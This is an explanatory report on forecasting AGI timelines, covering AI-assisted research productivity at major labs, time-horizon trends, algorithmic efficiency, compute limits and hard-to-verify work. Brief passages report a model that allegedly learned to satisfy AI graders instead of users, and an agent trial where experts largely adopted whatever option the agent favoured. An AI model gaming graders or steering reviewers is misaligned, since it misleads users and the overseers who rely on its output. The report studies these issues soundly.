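| Estimate for Anthropic | What became faster or larger | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Employee poll, March 2026 | Own output, with Mythos Preview | 4 |
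| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Research labour | 1.55 |
| Code count, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | Each researcher's output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Own productivity, with the best internal model | 12 |
| METR, October 2026 | Growth in models' abilities, from all causes | 2 (1.3 to 3) |

### Choosing what to research

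AI is already much faster than people at some experiments with a fixed goal. In one of its regular tests, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that AI could speed up real training by as much.

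Anthropic has also had agents run a whole project, on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

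To test whether Claude could also choose what to do next, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when one of its researchers, investigating an open-ended problem, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

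This doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic picked moments when a person had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held for all decisions, researchers would have to choose badly at least 68% of the time for Claude to win more than half. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's proposal.

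The comparison between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same moments. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 or 9 points, so a rise of 13 points is only moderately strong evidence of improvement.

Anthropic argues that progress doesn't depend on Claude acquiring good research taste. It says that most advances in AI are incremental, and that even if people keep choosing the research directions, each person can steer much more work than before.

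### OpenAI's record

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

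Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how often agents succeeded without human help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents.

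Success also varies greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
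| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reported that, in broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. By Amdahl's law, the work agents do poorly will take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over the rest.

OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining, the first stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people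 with every idea they named.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, and the figure it implies is much lower than the one Anthropic's employees gave when asked directly how much faster they work.

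OpenAI's benchmark results show less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap, so they don't show a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

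In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

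In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (covered in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have started to help more in the weeks between the October account and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any AI help with research. The October account is stronger evidence because it includes measurements.

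### Real research tasks and projected time horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the records from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He finds that, at 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

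Naam estimated the projected horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. METR had not measured them directly. The ratios of 33 and 41 use scores matched to the companies' models. For the most capable models as of 1 September, the same conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

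OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks and fits METR's curve to their success rates.

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

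The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures. The table also supports his conclusion that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predict. But the doubling time at 50% success is five months, which is much closer to METR's 3.6 months. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit it.

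The gap in horizon length is also large at a 50% success rate. If Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February had doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 56 hours by October, 25 times OpenAI's figure of 2 hours 13 minutes.

Much of this gap could come from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR's times come from people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff on some of METR's own programming jobs. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know its systems, the same tasks would be 5 to 18 times as long on METR's scale. Naam's ratio of 33 would then fall to about 2 to 7.

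METR's tasks are also clear and self-contained, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request or one that nobody could complete. Critics pointed out the problem of impossible tasks to Naam. Like faulty tasks in METR's suite, impossible requests affect the measured horizon most at high success rates. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of an agent's ability.

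Critics also told Naam that the Epoch index might not be the best basis for the conversion and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's matched ratios partly address the second objection, since they don't compare OpenAI's results with another company's best model. But they can't show how well Anthropic's agents do on Anthropic's own research. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, with another Claude as the judge, but it hasn't published a breakdown by task length like OpenAI's.

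METR's finding at Anthropic could hold even if Naam is right about how little agents can finish alone. The speed-up there came mainly from people working with AI, and an agent that needs correcting every few hours can still save a researcher days of work.

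## Algorithmic progress, computing power and diminishing returns

Faster researchers bring AGI closer only as far as the other inputs to AI progress allow, and much of the case for later dates rests on limits to those inputs. After about 2030, companies may be unable to add computing power as fast as they do now, and better methods may get harder to find. A large number of AI researchers may also achieve little if they must share the same chips.

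### Effective compute and how researchers estimate it

Effective compute, the main quantity in the AI Futures Model, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year.

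Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to infer efficiency from the models they release. Anson Ho describes two ways to do this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The simpler one is to pick a level of performance and see how the training compute of the models that reach it falls over time. Few models are near any one level, so comparing a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computing, but a fivefold gain every month would be a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

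The alternative is to fit a formula that relates performance to training compute and date across many models. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. Their formula assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has since argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

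Both approaches miss much of the gain from reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, because there is little public data on those stages. Ho's best guess for all training is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Both figures are far below the usual estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

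Scale explains most of the difference. The transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, has a larger advantage in larger training runs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

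On this account, developers got most of their "algorithmic progress" by training ever larger versions of a design from 2017. A developer who kept to very small training runs would have made only about 20-fold progress over the whole period, or 1.3-fold a year.

The extrapolation is long, because the training runs of 2023 used about 100,000 times as much computing as the largest LSTM experiments. The study also leaves out everything after 2023, including reasoning models, which Ho thinks brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. The 2024 paper had concluded from data on published models that scale-dependent gains were negligible. Ho, who co-wrote it, now gives the newer result considerable weight, though he doesn't think it settles the matter.

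Better data is another possible source of progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Better data alone made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs alone made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year. Large models may gain less from carefully filtered text. Most of these collections are also selected from the same scrape of the web, so the gains from filtering must eventually run out.

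| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training, published models | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly network design, at the scale of the largest runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public data and designs, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 (2 to 50) |

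The source of efficiency gains matters most if growth in computing slows. Suppose training compute, which now grows about 4.5-fold a year, grew only 2.1-fold, half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency still tripled every year, effective compute would grow 6.4-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold. Assuming the time horizon depends only on effective compute, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5. But if efficiency improves only because training runs grow, its growth would halve too. Effective compute would then grow 3.7-fold a year, and the horizon would double every 7.2 months.

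If computing power stopped growing, the older view implies that efficiency would keep tripling every year, while the two small-scale experiments suggest it would grow 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. Even the experiments' range may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever more computing power. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other methods. Ho also notes that models improved a good deal in 2025 without much growth in training compute, an improvement he attributes mainly to better data.

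### How long computing power can keep growing

AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking chips and factory capacity from other uses. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin expects AI to take a huge share of all computer chips and memory made by 2030. An industry that uses a tenth of the supply can grow tenfold by outbidding the makers of phones, games and ordinary computers, but it can't repeat that growth once it has the whole supply.

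After that, growth has to come from more factories and better chips. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is growing by about 20% a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance, adds roughly 40% a year. Together they would increase computing power 1.7-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold now. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the present rate.

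Money is another limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year, and finds that it is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in four years, roughly a third of current US GDP. Chips are already scarce. The cost of computing had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

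Kwa and colleagues expected in 2025 that limits on computing would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that companies would partly make up for it by investing more in better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, predict a stronger effect. In their model, better methods come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on computing. Efficiency therefore grows in proportion to computing, and so does the time horizon:

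growth of horizon = c × growth of computing

Here both growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. This relationship was checked by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members are built with nearly the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as the theoretical model requires, though it levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute.

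If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the forecast date for a 50% time horizon of one work-month moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the increase in the horizon comes after spending growth slows.

These delays depend on how fast horizons grow before the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues started from METR's original seven-month doubling time. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon from February would grow to a work-month by spring 2027 and a work-year by spring 2028. A slowdown that begins in 2028 would hardly affect either date. Limits on chips are therefore a strong argument for later dates only if the recent growth in horizons doesn't last, or if AGI needs far more than these horizons measure. Their model also assumes that research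 labour is never the constraint, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips.

### How much harder ideas get to find

In most industries, steady progress takes more and more researchers, because the easy discoveries are made first. Wiblin reports a conversation with an AI researcher who said that some tasks that took a year during his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Such productivity gains have kept AI progress roughly steady without speeding it up much.

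Economists measure diminishing returns with the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort (people and computing together) to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. In the simplest model with that return, efficiency is proportional to all the research effort ever spent. If effort stopped growing today, the next doubling of efficiency would take about 11 months, the one after that 22 months and the third 44. If effort keeps tripling every year, each doubling takes under eight months.

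AI could supply the extra effort, and Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much it would have to supply for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points. With a return of 1, further progress takes ten times the effort after a tenfold gain in efficiency. So a 15-point gain must raise research effort at least tenfold, or about 15% per point.

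Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the staff probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining but that the loop was getting stronger.

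The answer changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho's best guess of tenfold is right, 9% is already enough. But if AI only doubled research effort over those 16 points, the true figure is about 4%, which is too low in every row. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled doesn't settle the question, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing.

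Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others, and the slower parts would then limit overall progress. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### A hundred times as many researchers on the same chips

If an AI company could run AI researchers that did the work of 100 times its present research staff, but had no additional chips for experiments, how much faster its methods improved would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this kind of substitution with a production function. In the formulas below, L is research labour, K is computing for experiments and Y is the pace of progress, with all three set to 1 at today's levels.

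The Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights is:

Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5

A hundredfold increase in L makes progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. More labour always helps, though by less and less.

The CES function (constant elasticity of substitution) adds a number ρ that sets how easily one input can replace the other:

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −1, the two inputs are strong complements, so each is of little use without the other. The pace is then 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a job in which half the time goes on experiments that researchers can't speed up. Even an infinite number of researchers would only double the pace.

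| ρ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |

The speed-up from extra labour also depends on the weight given to computing. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a Cobb-Douglas function that gives computing a weight of two-thirds, so a hundredfold increase in labour yields only a 4.6-fold speed-up. OpenAI's survey of its research staff implies a similar result. Staff would have given up 40% of their team or 30% of its computing to keep their coding agents. If those two losses are equally bad, the weight on computing is about 0.6 and the speed-up is 6.6-fold.

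The most direct attempt to measure ρ, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced two opposite results. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to that change by using much more computing per employee, computing and labour are good substitutes. In one of the two results, the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ), was 2.58. Any value above 1 means that abundant labour can make up for scarce computing.

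They then accounted for the growth in model size. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, each experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. With this change, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

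The data can't show which of these versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second result in particular could be badly off.

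Without a good measurement of ρ for AI research, people argue by analogy with other industries, where economists' estimates for labour and capital run from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research. The industrial estimates reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better researchers can design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones. And when training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of performance on the same chips.

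Davidson's best argument is that progress has not slowed, as it should have if it depended on the very large experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The number of experiments near the size of the largest training run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 6- to 10-fold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* likewise estimates that full automation would at first speed up progress in methods 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8.

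That argument assumes researchers produced the past gains. If much of the improvement came from training larger models with old inventions, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a million brilliant researchers could not reproduce it with a fixed supply of chips. They would need to invent something as important as the transformer, and some inventions look unremarkable until someone tries them at large scale. Davidson puts the chance that AI could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware at 10 to 40%, and Ho puts it at about 15%.

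AI agents that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. As that share rises, agents and experiments will compete for the same chips. Data could also become scarce, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

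The evidence is consistent with both a doubling and a tenfold speed-up. The difference may matter less than it seems for whether AGI arrives before 2030, because companies' computing power is still growing fast. It matters a great deal if that growth slows before AGI arrives.

### Whether a new method is missing

Some people who expect later dates think current methods lack something essential, so neither more computing power nor more efficiency would be enough. They usually mention three abilities: continual learning, which means learning on the job and retaining what is learned, as a new employee does over months; sample efficiency, which means learning from few examples; and original insight, which goes beyond recombining what is in the training data.

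In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach AI companies' models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if AI that learns like a person were close, because such an AI could pick up the skills on the job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

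In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called the output of AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin dated the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found they could trust with sizeable projects. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. The best explanation he knew of was that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had made each step more reliable, until long chains of steps usually worked.

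This is good evidence against the claim that agents need a new method to become useful. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since an agent can be very useful for programming and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026) that models had improved mainly because companies trained them on much more and better data, with little clear progress in how much they learn from each example. For a company that can afford to collect the data, this may work as well as learning more from each example, but it will not for jobs that differ between workplaces or leave few records to train on.

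The objection about original insight looks like the weakest of the three. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. It worked through possible approaches one at a time and borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin was unsure how relevant this was to AGI, because mathematics suits AI unusually well, but the result was new.

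AGI may not require a new method, and if it does, nobody can predict when that method will be discovered. The missing-method argument is therefore best treated as a reason to give some probability to much later dates. Karpathy's forecast shows the risk of using the argument to estimate a specific number of years.

### What agents cost to run

AI that could do a person's work would change little if it cost more than the person. In January 2026 Wiblin thought AI was heading in that direction, because models were producing ever longer chains of reasoning, which he believed accounted for more than half of the previous year's gains. He later changed his mind because Redwood Research found that, on METR's tasks, the cost of getting an agent to succeed had stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labour, even as the tasks became longer. Agents were reasoning for longer mainly because the tasks were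 longer, which also raises the cost of having a person do them.

If an agent costs 3% as much as a person, a company could give it about 30 times as much computing power without paying more than it would for a person. That could improve results on important work, but the gain would come only once, and both people and models get less from each extra hour on the same problem.

The price of a given level of performance is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) for the same benchmark performance may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer falls 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only 3.2-fold on another, AIME 2024.

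If prices fall tenfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a task that an agent does today for 3% of a person's pay would cost 0.3% a year from now. Cost is therefore unlikely to delay AGI by much, although a shortage of chips could still limit how many agents can run at once. On METR's tasks, however, a program checks the result at almost no cost. If a person had to check it, and checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, the total would be 13% of the cost of having a person do the task today, and it would stay above 10% however cheap the agent became.

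## Open-ended work that cannot be checked automatically

The difficulty of checking work affects training as well as cost, because reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a program to score each attempt. No program can do that for open-ended tasks such as choosing a research project or running a shop, where success is a matter of judgement. Forecasters disagree about whether training on code and mathematics will also make AI good at such work.

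### Why coding and mathematics improve first

Suppose a model tries a programming problem ten times and two attempts pass the tests. One common form of this training scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, then compares each score with the group's average, which here is 0.2. Training makes the steps in the two passes more likely, because they scored 0.8 above the average, and the steps in the eight failures slightly less likely, because they scored 0.2 below it. If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

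A developer therefore needs many problems of suitable difficulty and many attempts at them. A set of tests that runs in one minute can score more than 500,000 attempts a year, one after another, and developers can run thousands of copies at once. If a business decision takes three months to prove right or wrong, the developer gets four results a year. Extra copies help less with such decisions, because nobody can restart a real company from the same day and try a different one.

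Slow feedback is also hard to interpret. When a shop closes after a year, no one can tell from the closure alone which of the manager's many decisions caused it. Wiblin gives the example of a chief executive, who has to work out what deserves attention and may never learn whether a choice was right. He reports that METR and others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because programmers are expensive and code is useful for AI research. Some of AI's lead in coding may therefore come from priorities that companies could change.

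Developers can have people judge the work instead, but people are slow and they disagree. If each judge picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, a developer needs the majority vote of nine independent judges to be right 95% of the time. The model can also influence the judges. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On questions with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Those choices were not necessarily mistakes, but they show that an expert's approval can depend heavily on what the agent recommended, so a model trained on such approval could be rewarded for being persuasive.

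Using another AI as the grader is cheap and fast, but a model can learn to produce work that the grader rates highly instead of work that the user wants. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but often unable to work out what the user wanted, and as very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

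### The carry-over question

If abilities learned on verifiable tasks carry over to other work, developers don't need to train a model on every kind of work. Some abilities probably do carry over, such as keeping track of a long plan and noticing one's own errors, which are useful both for writing a compiler and for managing a café. But a model gets much less practice at deciding which of many problems matters most when every training task comes with a stated goal.

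If a developer trains a model further on verifiable tasks alone, it is an open question how much the model will improve on open-ended tasks for a given improvement on verifiable ones.

The rate at which AI improves at open-ended work could change the date of AGI by years. Suppose that AI is now as good at open-ended work as it was at verifiable work 18 months ago, and that it will reach a certain level at verifiable work in two years. If it improves at both at the same pace, it would reach that level at open-ended work in three and a half years. If it improves half as fast at open-ended work, it would take seven years.

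Epoch AI provides indirect evidence, having found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models tackle without external tools. A program can score those problems too, so the gains may not have spread even to verifiable work in a form that companies had not trained for. But only about a year of WeirdML results predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

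### Messier tasks and human reviewers

METR looked for an effect of messiness in the paper that introduced time horizons, first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers scored the messiness of their longer tasks by counting how many each had of 16 properties that make real work harder, such as mistakes that can't be undone or a situation that changes while the agent is working. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on this scale.

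Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Witkin stresses that no model got above 30% on the messier half. But METR found that success rates on the messier half had not clearly risen more slowly than on the cleaner half. This is evidence for a delay rather than a lasting gap, but only for tasks that score in the lower half of the messiness scale.

In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. The first was automatic scoring, which limits the form a solution can take and leaves less need for judgement. None of the tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes.

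METR later compared automatic scoring with human judgement of the same work. For a study published in March 2026, it recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

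The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their automatic test scores.

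Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made some progress on what the maintainers wanted.

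METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments and revises, and better instructions would probably fix many of the faults. The changes were also small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), so the study can't show how maintainers would treat a large new program. The 68% figure may matter more for training. Experts turned down about a third of the work that their own projects had already accepted, so even careful human review is a noisy signal to learn from.

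### METR's tests of judgement

METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take a person weeks. It had also tried agents on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. From these trials and other evidence, it concluded that agents were significantly weaker when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do.

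In November, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

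Designing evaluations is METR's own job, so the first test is close to real research work. Nobody could write a program to recognise a good answer. The results depend on the standards of one organisation's staff, but in most research jobs too, a few colleagues decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

The models had still improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can evidently clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

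### Tests of whole jobs

A worker also has to decide what to do next, deal with other people and live with the consequences of earlier decisions. Several groups have tried to test more of these demands together. Wiblin described the results below in July 2026, except where another date is given.

OpenAI's GDPval is the most systematic of these tests. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including estate agents and financial advisers, wrote specific tasks that can be done on a computer. In September 2025, the best models outperformed the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

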